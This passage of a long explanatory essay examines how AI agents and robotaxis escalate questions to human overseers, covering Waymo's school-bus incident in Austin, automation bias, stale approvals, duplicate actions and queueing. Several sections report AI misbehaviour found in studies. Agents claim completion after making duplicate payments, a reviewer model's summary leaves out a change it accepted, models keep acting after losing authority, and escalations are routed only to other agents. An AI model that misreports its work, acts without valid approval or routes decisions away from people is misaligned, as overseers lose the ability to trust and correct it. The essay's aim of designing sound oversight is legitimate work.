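People check more carefully when they know what depends on their answer. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task when the stakes were higher or checking was easier. She also cites a review by Fok and Weld, which concluded that explanations rarely make a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone, unless the explanation helps the person verify the answer. A link to the open order therefore helps the clerk more than a paragraph about why the agent favours Odense.

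Each question should also cover only one thing. If the agent asks whether the invoice came from Odense and qualifies for early payment, "no" could apply to either half.

### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built its remote assistance around questions. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car can ask a remote human agent which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video.

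The agent can answer by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, proposing a path. The car evaluates the advice and remains in control. It keeps using its sensors while it waits for an answer, so it can carry on alone if the situation clears. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

Waymo's remote staff don't supervise the cars between questions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company saying they "are not passively monitoring a vehicle". This avoids the constant monitoring that failed in Tempe, but it also means the agents, about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, usually know nothing about a scene until the question arrives.

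Other companies divide the work differently. May Mobility told a US senator that its remote staff can suggest driving choices or approve vehicle proposals that fall outside pre-approved behavior. For those proposals, the design is close to action-by-action approval. Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

Some of the work at Waymo doesn't start with a question either. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

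### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus doing this on an undivided street like East Oltorf. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

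Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent said no, but it describes the sequence of events clearly enough to test some common assumptions about asking people for help.

### When waiting is safer than asking

Systems usually ask a person because the answer is expected to be safer than what the machine would do alone. But in Austin, the machine had correctly stopped, and the person's answer made it go.

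Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars stop for what might be a loading school bus, and in 900 cases it is one. Remote agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. If every car asks an agent and follows the answer, 18 will drive past a loading bus and could hit a child. If every car instead waits until the bus moves off or folds its stop arms, none will drive past a loading bus, but 100 will wait unnecessarily, probably for only a minute or two.

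A person is still needed if the bus has broken down and its lights stay on for an hour. The car could delay asking until it has waited longer than a normal stop takes.

This argument assumes that the car would have kept waiting, which Waymo's cars didn't always do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a defect in which cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus set off again too early. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars before the January incident. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by the time the investigation opened, including at least four after a software update in November. The January case is therefore evidence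 against the agent's answer, but it doesn't establish that the car was reliably cautious.

It doesn't show that people are generally worse at this than cars, either. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, and Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News he was confident that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers. But Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

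In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the 2025 recall worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

In *Advice, not control* (2026), its account of remote assistance, Waymo says that the car can use or reject an agent's suggestions. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this early in 2026. His office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven assured him their vehicles would ignore dangerous or outdated guidance from a remote agent. Zoox, for example, said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

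Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these claims, and it does, though probably more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent draws a path through a parked truck, the car can detect the truck and reject the path. A factual answer is harder to reject, because the car asks only after its own sensors have failed to settle the question. When the agent said there were no active signals, the car may have had no firm evidence to the contrary.

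The car could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. In the example of 1,000 stops, the agents say "No" to 18 of the 900 loading buses and to 98 of the 100 other vehicles:

18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still about one in six, even though the agents are right 98% of the time. A car that treats the answer as final will go, but it should stay stopped if it combines the answer with its earlier estimate. If that estimate had been 50%, a "No" would lower the chance to 2%, which still seems high for driving past children. The NTSB hasn't published the car's estimate or how much weight the car gave the answer.

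Markey's office also raises the possibility that the agent didn't hold a US driver's license, or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Waymo requires all its remote agents to hold a driver's license, but the roughly half who work abroad need only a local one. This agent was in Michigan, so the overseas rule probably doesn't explain the mistake. Waymo puts the median one-way delay from its US centers at about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short wouldn't hide a stop arm that stayed out the whole time, although a frozen picture might.

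Every company refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Without that number and a count of wrong answers, outsiders can't calculate the agents' error rate, the h in the earlier threshold. Markey has since urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said he is working on legislation, according to his Senate office.

### What "No" can mean

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. The last meaning would not justify driving on, but the car had no way to distinguish it from the other two.

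The question, as quoted by the NTSB, also omitted the fact that the car had stopped for the bus and would pass it if the agent answered "No". The agent may have known this from the video or from training. But asking "Should I drive past this bus?" would make the consequence explicit, so the person wouldn't have to infer it from a question about what the vehicle is.

A safer version would ask separately about the red lights and the stop arms, and offer "yes", "no" and "can't see" as answers to each. The car would move only if both answers were "no". An agent who misread one signal might still notice the other, though one looking at the wrong vehicle would get both wrong. Answering might take a few more seconds, which matters little when the car is stationary.

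Yes/no questions are fine when they concern one visible fact and a mistake is easy to correct. For example, if a delivery robot asks whether a gate is open and the person wrongly says yes, the robot can try the gate and stop when it finds it closed.

The mistake in Austin would have been hard to catch from inside the system, because once the agent had answered, nothing prompted the agent or the car to report a problem. Koopman points out that most of the reports about Waymo and school buses come from Austin because the buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. An audit needs outside evidence like those recordings.

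### Air France 447

A system can also ask for far too much. On the night of June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The readings disagreed, so the computers could no longer determine the aircraft's speed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the normal stall protection. The captain was on a rest break, so two copilots had to take over.

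The BEA, France's air accident investigator, found in its final report that the false readings lasted about a minute at most. In that time the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed. It then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

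Only the airspeed had become uncertain, but the crew had to take over all the flying. They flew by hand at high altitude, in the dark, with controls that responded differently from usual and several alarms distracting them. The BEA found that the copilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

A system built to escalate one decision might have held the nose and engine power roughly steady, told the crew that the speed readings disagreed and asked which to trust. This might not have saved the flight, because the automation had lost an input it was designed to depend on and an aircraft can't stop while the crew thinks. The pilots may also have been unable to say which reading was right, so it might have been more helpful to tell them that the aircraft was flying normally and that nothing needed to change for the next minute.

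### Regaining awareness

People who haven't been following events need time to grasp what is around them and what it means, which engineers call situation awareness. In 2017 Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, then asked them to reproduce the final scene by placing cars on a map. Their placements improved with longer clips until about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

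A person can take control much sooner than they understand the situation. Eriksson and Stanton, also in 2017, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when nothing was urgent. The drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Judging by the traffic clips, many of these drivers would have taken the wheel before they knew how fast the cars around them were going.

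Neither experiment involved remote agents, who can replay video but can't see the road directly. The results still suggest that a system should ask about things that aren't moving. A person needs less awareness of the scene to tell whether a stop arm is out than to judge whether there is room to pull out between two moving cars. When the answer does depend on movement, the system should send several seconds of earlier video with the question, and it should treat an answer that comes back after only two seconds with caution.

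People may get worse at handling escalated cases as the system improves. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does alone, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they are needed. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. The accounts clerk, for example, might process twenty ordinary invoices by hand each month to stay able to recognize an unusual one.

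### Deference to a suggestion

The invoice question above doesn't include a recommendation about which firm is right. Jarmak's own agents do make a recommendation, which can speed up the person's answer but can also change it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish this from anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own.

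A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how much suggestions can sway specialists. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
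| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. The most experienced group scored about 71% overall, and the least experienced about 62%.

This matters more for a system that escalates than for one that gives advice on everything, because the escalated cases are those where the system is least certain, and its recommendations on them are wrong more often than usual. A clerk who has learned that the system handles 99% of ordinary invoices correctly may trust its recommendations on escalated invoices just as much, even if only 70% of those are right.

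Jarmak cites a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. A system should therefore give the real deadline when it asks a question, and shouldn't ask for an answer within a minute if it can safely wait until Friday.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the person has recorded their own answer. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and argue that it prevents anchoring and leaves a record that others can examine.

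The best evidence Jarmak cites for such methods is an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think when they would otherwise just accept a suggestion. These methods reduced overreliance on the AI but didn't eliminate it, while simply explaining the AI's suggestions didn't reduce it. They mainly helped people who tend to enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also gave the most effective methods the worst ratings, so a company that chooses its interface by a satisfaction survey may reject the most effective version.

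Pre-commitment also lets a company measure whether its recommendations help. Suppose a clerk answers 100 questions and at first disagrees with the agent on 20 of them. After seeing the agent's recommendations, she changes 15 of those answers. If ten changes correct a mistake and five replace a right answer with a wrong one, the recommendations produce a net gain of five correct answers. If they instead produce a net loss of five, the company should stop showing them.

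Judging first takes longer than clicking "approve", and the person still has to be able to judge. That seems reasonable for 60 questions a month, but it would be hard to keep up for a developer who gets dozens of permission prompts a day, which is another reason to ask fewer questions.

### Asking for reasons

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest short prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These are meant to make people examine a decision they might otherwise approve without scrutiny. They cite earlier research on such prompts but don't test them on people overseeing agents.

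Asking a person for a reason works best when the answer must include something they can only know by looking. Jarmak contrasts asking whether someone has reviewed a change, which they can answer by ticking a box, with asking which test proves that a forbidden action is still blocked. In Austin, the equivalent would be asking the agent what the stop arms were doing. On the Hansen invoice, the clerk might have to pick the document that settled the matter.

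Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may start to enter meaningless text in a box that asks for their reasons, or bypass the step. A list of specific observations is harder to fill in without thinking than an empty field, and easier to compare with the evidence afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that companies remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. For example, a remote agent whose bonus depended on how quickly cars got moving again would have an incentive to answer "No".

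### A second opinion for grave cases

For the most consequential actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a second person review the decision. The EU's rule for remote biometric identification already requires two people to confirm a match separately. This separation is important because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may defer to it.

Suppose two remote agents must both say "No" before a car may pass a possible school bus. If each is wrong about 2% of loading buses and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of cases. But agents often make mistakes for the same reason, such as a van that hides the stop arm in the video. If a shared cause like this makes both of them wrong in 1% of cases, a second agent can at best halve the risk, from 2% to 1%. Giving the second agent a different camera angle, or asking the bus company, would help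 more than adding another person who watches the same video.

An extra opinion adds delay and takes staff time, so it makes sense to save it for cases where a mistake would be grave and the answer would let the system leave a safe state. An answer that keeps the car stopped doesn't need confirmation. An extra opinion is also useful when the car and the agent disagree. If the car's software classifies a bus as probably loading and the agent says it isn't, one of them is wrong, and the car can keep waiting while someone else looks.

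## Pausing, waiting and resuming

A clerk may take an hour to answer a question about the Hansen invoice, or a whole weekend. Meanwhile the agent's server may restart, or a colleague may pay the invoice by hand. An escalating system needs a procedure that still gives the right result when this happens:

1. Save the state of the task, including everything the agent has already done.
2. Block the disputed action.
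3. Register the question, with a deadline and a named person who owns the decision.
4. Continue only the work that doesn't depend on the answer.
5. Accept one answer, from someone entitled to give it.
6. Check that the facts behind the answer still hold.
7. Carry out the action once.
8. Record the question, the answer, who gave it and what happened.

### Saving the state

If the agent keeps the task only in memory, a restart erases it, and the agent has no record of the question the clerk is answering. If the agent saves the task but not the steps it has completed, it may repeat them after a restart. For example, an agent that pays the first of two instalments and then asks about the second could pay the first one again.

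Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested pausing and resuming in five widely used frameworks for building agents. CrewAI's documentation states that a restored task won't repeat completed work, but in the tests CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LangGraph didn't repeat them after a pause for a person, but it did after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats the earlier part of a step by design, and its documentation tells developers to make that part safe to repeat. No two frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves an agent from one to another may introduce duplicate payments without warning. Khan tested particular versions, has not yet released the test materials, and doesn't estimate how often these failures occur.

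### Blocking the disputed action

The block should sit outside the agent, because an agent that is trying to finish its task may look for a way around it. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes one way to do this. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires in March 2027. In one earlier version, the section on timeouts was an empty placeholder.

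In Sato's design, a controller separate from the agent puts the session into a pending state when it needs a human decision. Until a valid answer arrives, the controller refuses every change the agent requests, whatever permissions the agent has. The agent may still read records and make plans. If another problem comes up with the same booking or document, the controller adds it to the open question instead of sending a second one. Because of this block, anyone who can trigger questions can freeze the work, so Sato requires limits on how often an agent can raise them.

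The procedure above is looser, because it lets the agent continue with unrelated work. The agent can easily move on to other invoices, but some work depends on the answer in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if the agent reports how much the company owes each supplier, it has to put the Hansen invoice under one of the two firms, or leave it out and say so.

A person isn't always the right remedy for a blocked action. In June 2026, Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, made "escalate" one of six operations that a control system can use besides simply allowing or denying an action:

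| Operation | An example from the accounts department |
|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the payment run |
| Escalate | Ask the finance manager whether to make the payment |
| Narrow | Take away the agent's access to bank details |
| Modify | Correct the payment date before the payment goes out |
| Defer | Hold the payment until the new budget starts on Monday |
| Rollback | Reverse an entry the agent has already made |

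Escalating and deferring have different staffing needs, because a payment that only has to wait until Monday needs nobody's attention. In Tallam's design, the control system can step in at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to the final record, so a question about a plan can reach a person before the agent starts carrying it out. Tallam tested the core of the decision program, which takes a few microseconds per decision, but has not tested the whole design with working agents.

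### A question with an owner

If the agent sends its question to "the finance team", ten people may each assume that a colleague will deal with it. Sato's controller instead sends the question to the first person on an ordered list, and if the message can't be delivered, it tries the next person at once. It accepts answers only from people on the list, who each sign with a personal digital key. The draft sets out what the controller does if nobody responds, but it leaves the duties of the people on the list to a later document.

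Sometimes no person reads an escalated question. Pan's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes an agent that escalated by opening support tickets. Another team had a second agent sorting those tickets to keep response times down. The second agent passed difficult tickets to a third, which used the same escalation tool when it was unsure. After six months, an audit found that no person had touched any of the escalations it sampled.

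Nobody noticed the problem because the usual statistics counted tickets created, and the system created a ticket every time. Pan recommends measuring the "human-touch rate", the share of escalations with at least one logged action by a person. Pan doesn't name the company, so the story illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is. Sato's signatures would guard against the problem only as long as nobody gives an agent the clerk's key.

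### When no answer comes

A system can do four things when the deadline passes without an answer:

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep waiting | Delay is cheap | Everyone forgets the question |
| Take a reversible option | Something has to happen soon, and one option is easy to undo | It turns out to be harder to undo than expected |
| Ask someone else | Another person has the knowledge and authority | The deadline passes while the question moves from person to person |
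| Abandon the task | The task no longer has a purpose, or keeping it open does harm | Half-finished work stays behind |

Suppose an agent has to pay one of two firms named Hansen, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Paying the wrong firm costs $500 to sort out, and paying late costs $10 a day. Guessing has an expected cost of $250, so waiting for a person to answer is cheaper if it takes less than 25 days. In the meantime, the agent could prepare both payments without sending them, which saves time later and is easy to undo.

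Sato requires the company to choose in advance what the controller does when a person doesn't answer in time. The controller can ask the next person, suspend the work, end the session or approve the action automatically. Once everyone on the list has failed to answer, it can only suspend the work or end the session, and it suspends the work by default. The time limits add up, so a list of three people with 30 minutes each can take 90 minutes, which is too long for a question that arrives at 11 a.m. with a noon deadline.

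Automatic approval is the most doubtful of these choices. It resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person has a limited time to veto an action. Silence could mean that the clerk approved of the payment or that the clerk was away and hadn't seen it. Sato forbids automatic approval for actions the company classes as high-value, and requires a check against company policy before any other automatic approval. I would go further and never use automatic approval to send money.

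### Where it is safe to wait

An unfinished invoice can wait over the weekend without harming anyone, but a car that stops, even for a good reason, can cause a crash or block an ambulance.

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The risk is "minimal" compared with the other options, and may still be considerable. Depending on the road and on which of its systems still work, the car might reach a parking space or the hard shoulder, or have to stop in its lane. Reaching a parking space or the shoulder requires more driving, which the car may no longer be able to do safely.

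A car should therefore ask for help while it can still choose where to wait. If it notices unusual traffic cones 200 meters ahead, it can slow down, send the question and look for a place to pull over. If it doesn't ask until it is among the cones, it may block the road until somebody answers. Sato's rule that nothing may change while a question is open suits a booking, but a car in moving traffic can't follow it. In Austin, the Waymo car was already in a good place to wait, because the law required traffic to stop for the bus.

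Document tasks can also have points where an agent shouldn't pause. If an agent is moving money between two accounts and stops to ask a question after taking it out of the first, the money is missing from both until someone answers. The agent should ask either before starting the transfer or after finishing it.

### Answers that go stale

The agent asks the clerk on Monday whether to pay the Hansen invoice. A colleague pays it by hand on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the clerk, who doesn't know this, says yes. If the agent acts on that answer, it will pay the invoice a second time.

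*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how agents read something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also arises when a language model gives the approval, and *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether that approval was right when given from whether it still holds when the system acts.

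*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested LangChain's software for human approval with five models. While a change was waiting for approval, the test altered a fact the approval depended on. LangChain carried out all 28 changes that reached this stage, because it didn't recheck anything before resuming. With an added check, the system refused all 28. A more careful model wouldn't have helped, because LangChain didn't give the model a turn between the alteration and the action.

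When the model does get a turn, telling it about the change helps a good deal. In another test, each model had 36 runs in which it lost its authority to act partway through. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead anyway in 30 runs without notice and in none with it. Notice reduced the number from 25 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 34 to 10 for Gemma, a smaller model.

The simplest check compares version numbers and discards the person's answer if anyone has edited the record since. This blocks some actions that are still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data snapshot that has passed validation and is ready for release. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change its version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. They recommend checking the facts that affect whether the action is safe.

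For the Hansen payment, the agent could save three facts with the question: the invoice is unpaid, the order is open and the bank account is the same. If someone has corrected a typo in the delivery address, the clerk's answer is still valid. If the bank account has changed, the agent should ask again and point out the change.

This check and the payment should be a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Santos-Grueiro found that systems that rechecked an approval in a separate step just before acting still went ahead when someone withdrew the approval between the check and the action.

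### Acting once

An agent can act twice on one valid answer, because large systems often run several copies of a program and more than one may pick up the clerk's reply. In 36 of Khan's 40 test configurations, every copy that resumed the same waiting task carried out the action, so ten copies would make ten payments. Khan's remedy is to have each copy claim the answer in a shared database, which lets only the first proceed. Sato's controller likewise rejects a second answer to a settled question, even an identical one, and logs the rejection.

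Duplicates also arise when the bank's reply goes missing. The payment may have gone through or failed, or it may still be on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) created such failures in 25,930 runs with simulated services. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models checked first and so repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent another, which led to duplicates in 56% of runs.

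An agent can't tell a lost payment request from a slow one by checking whether it has arrived, unless the agent knows the longest a request can take. Until the slow request arrives, the check gives the same result for both. An agent that resends every lost payment will therefore sometimes resend a slow one too.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When Li made every simulated service accept these keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The key must stay the same when the agent tries again. In two runs, the agent created a new key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both runs produced a duplicate. An escalating agent should therefore choose the key before it asks the clerk and save it with the rest of the task, so that it still has the key after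 a restart.

Li's results also suggest that asking a person can help prevent duplicate actions. When leading models had no way to look up whether an action had gone through, they asked a simulated operator in 87% of the relevant runs and produced duplicates in 13%. When they could look it up, they relied on what they found, and the duplicate rate was 28% to 31%. However, the simulated operator always knew whether the action had gone through, and a real clerk might not.

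In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A company's record of what happened should therefore come from the bank or the accounting system, not from the agent's summary. These percentages don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary work, because Li caused the failures on purpose.

### Working on credit

Some systems go ahead even with work that depends on the answer. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes software in which agents write both a program and its specifications. An agent that needs a decision above its authority files a request with a proposed answer, then carries on as if a person had accepted it. Grabowski calls this working "on credit". If the person later rejects the proposal, the agents have to undo whatever they built on it. That risk is reasonable with code, which is easy to undo, but not with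 payments.

A run ends as "asking" when the checks pass and the only unfinished parts of the goal are waiting for a person. Three of the later runs stopped with two, nine and six items outstanding. An earlier run had reported its status as "blocked" when it was only waiting for a person to deal with six items. Distinguishing the two avoids wasting the agent's time by sending it back to work on something only a person can decide.

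The software can also run unsupervised, with a reviewing model called H′ standing in for the person. H′ accepts or rejects each request exactly as the agent worded it, and leaves the request open if its confidence is below 0.6. A person reviews its answers after the run. Rejecting an answer blocks the project until the agents undo the work that relied on it.

Grabowski ran the same small project, a number-guessing game, once supervised and once unsupervised. The supervised run took 15 minutes and ended with one question, about recording which component the game's start command should launch. The unsupervised run took 32 minutes. In that run, H′ accepted a change in the person's place, but the closing summary left this out, and a later check revealed it. Grabowski has since fixed the summary. The same model played every role, so H′ was reviewing its own model's work.

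This is more honest than the ticket queue in Pan's story, because the company knows that a model is answering and a person eventually receives the decisions. But by then, rejecting an answer means throwing away finished work, which may make people more willing to let a mediocre decision stand.

### How far an answer reaches

When the clerk says that the invoice came from Odense, the answer could apply to this one invoice, every Hansen invoice in the current session, or all Hansen invoices from now on. Microsoft's Payables Agent uses the narrowest reading, applying an instruction only to the current step. A broader reading means fewer questions but may not be what the clerk meant.

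Suppose 12 more Hansen invoices without an address arrive over the next year, nine from Odense and three from Aarhus. A standing rule that all such invoices come from Odense saves $60, because the agent avoids 12 questions at the earlier price of $5 each. It also causes three wrong payments, which cost $1,500 at $500 each. These would be silent errors, because the rule removes the doubt that made the agent ask.

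The clerk's reason is a better basis for a rule than the clerk's answer. If the clerk chose Odense because that firm had an open order for exactly the right amount, the rule could be to pick the firm with a matching order and ask the clerk when neither or both firms have one. Before saving a rule like this, the agent should show it to the clerk with one or two example decisions.

Software can also broaden an approval without anyone deciding to. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and in the agent OpenClaw. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had approved running it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the software did more than the approval covered. For example, approving an exact command also let the same program run with different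 instructions, and trusting one folder let code from another folder run.

An "always allow" button can cause the same problem. Santos-Grueiro considers a standing permission valid only if the system records exactly what it covers and compares the full details of each new action with that record. "Always allow payments to Hansen in Odense, to this account, up to $5,000" is specific enough to meet this condition, but "always allow payments" sets no limit on the recipient, account or amount.

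Rules also seem to work better when a program enforces them. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of coding agents turn recurring problems into rules, then gave the rules to new agents with no memory of the earlier work. The new agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when a program also enforced them. The rules came from agents rather than people's answers, so this is only indirect evidence about escalation.

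In Grabowski's software, a person can also record a rejected request as a project decision so that the agents don't ask again. Only a person can grant permission to break a rule. Each permission has a named owner and an expiry date, and once it expires, the checks fail until someone renews it or fixes the problem. A standing answer about Hansen could also have an expiry date, and end early if either firm changes its bank account.

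## One person answering for many systems

Answering one agent's questions takes up little of a person's day, so one person can serve many agents. Uber's test center in Tempe had more than six operators per car because someone had to watch each car constantly. Waymo, whose cars request help when they need it, had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, which is still one employee for every ten cars.

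### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long the person then spends on it. Each robot takes up a share IE/(IE + NT) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

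FO = (IE + NT)/IE = NT/IE + 1

If an agent runs alone for four hours and then asks a question that takes three minutes to answer, the fan-out is 240/3 + 1, or 81 agents. Either doubling the time the agent runs alone or halving the time it takes to answer raises this to 161.

A high fan-out isn't always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without attention if it drives more slowly. An AI agent can raise its fan-out in a worse way, by guessing when it should ask. If it guesses at half its coherence breaks, its fan-out nearly doubles, and its silent errors may nearly double too. The fan-outs of two agents are therefore comparable only if the agents have similar recall.

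The formula also tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. Olsen and Wood tested it in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched for targets among trees and rocks. They first measured neglect time by timing how long a robot ran on its own before it got stuck. The result was consistently too high because, in actual use, people redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, or gave them short trips because they didn't trust them with long ones.

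Olsen and Wood also divide the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. An escalating system does most of the checking and choosing, since its trigger selects the cases, but it helps much less with recall. If recalling the case adds two minutes to a three-minute answer, the fan-out falls from 81 to 49.

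Waymo has one person on duty for every 43 cars, but it hasn't published how often the cars request help or how long an answer takes, so the ratio alone isn't enough to tell how busy the staff are. The company reports more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty. If every ride led to one question, each person would get one every 106 seconds, so questions are probably much less frequent than that.

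### The queue

Fan-out treats questions as if each arrived just as the person finished the last one. Real questions sometimes arrive together and have to wait.

Suppose a company runs 200 agents. Each asks once every four hours, and an answer takes three minutes on average. The agents ask 50 questions an hour, which is 150 minutes of work, or enough for 2.5 people. The standard way to estimate the wait is the M/M/c queue. It assumes that questions arrive at random, that answer times vary (many are short and a few are long), and that c people take questions from one shared line. If a is the work in units of people, here 2.5, the chance that a question has to wait is

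P = B/(S + B)

where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ/k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. The mean wait is P divided by the number of questions per hour that the team could answer beyond those it receives. With three people, B is 15.6 and S is 6.6, so P is 70%. They can answer 60 questions an hour and receive 50, so the mean wait is 0.70/10 of an hour, or 4.2 minutes.

| People | Share of time busy | Questions that wait | Mean wait | Mean wait if answers take 3.5 minutes |
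|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 4.2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 0.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 0.2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |

Adding a fourth person cuts the average wait by 85%, though it leaves the team idle for more than a third of the time. The spare time also makes the wait less sensitive to small changes. With three people, an extra 30 seconds per answer raises the average wait from about four minutes to 40. The 40-minute figure is a long-run average and somewhat too high, because an agent that is waiting doesn't ask anything new. Some good practices, such as having a clerk judge a case before seeing the agent's recommendation, take at least 30 seconds, so a team without spare time can't adopt them without causing long waits.

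Sharing one queue also shortens the wait. If each of the four people answered only for their own 50 agents, the average wait would rise from 0.6 minutes to five, because one person might have a queue while another was idle. But a person who always serves the same 50 agents needs less time to recall what each one is doing.

All these figures assume the agents get stuck independently. If one event, such as a change in the bank's payment form, makes all 200 ask at once, four people need 200 × 3/4 minutes, or two and a half hours, to answer them. The average agent waits about 75 minutes. If agents go back to work once answered and ask new questions at their usual rate, clearing the line takes nearly four hours.

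### The San Francisco blackout

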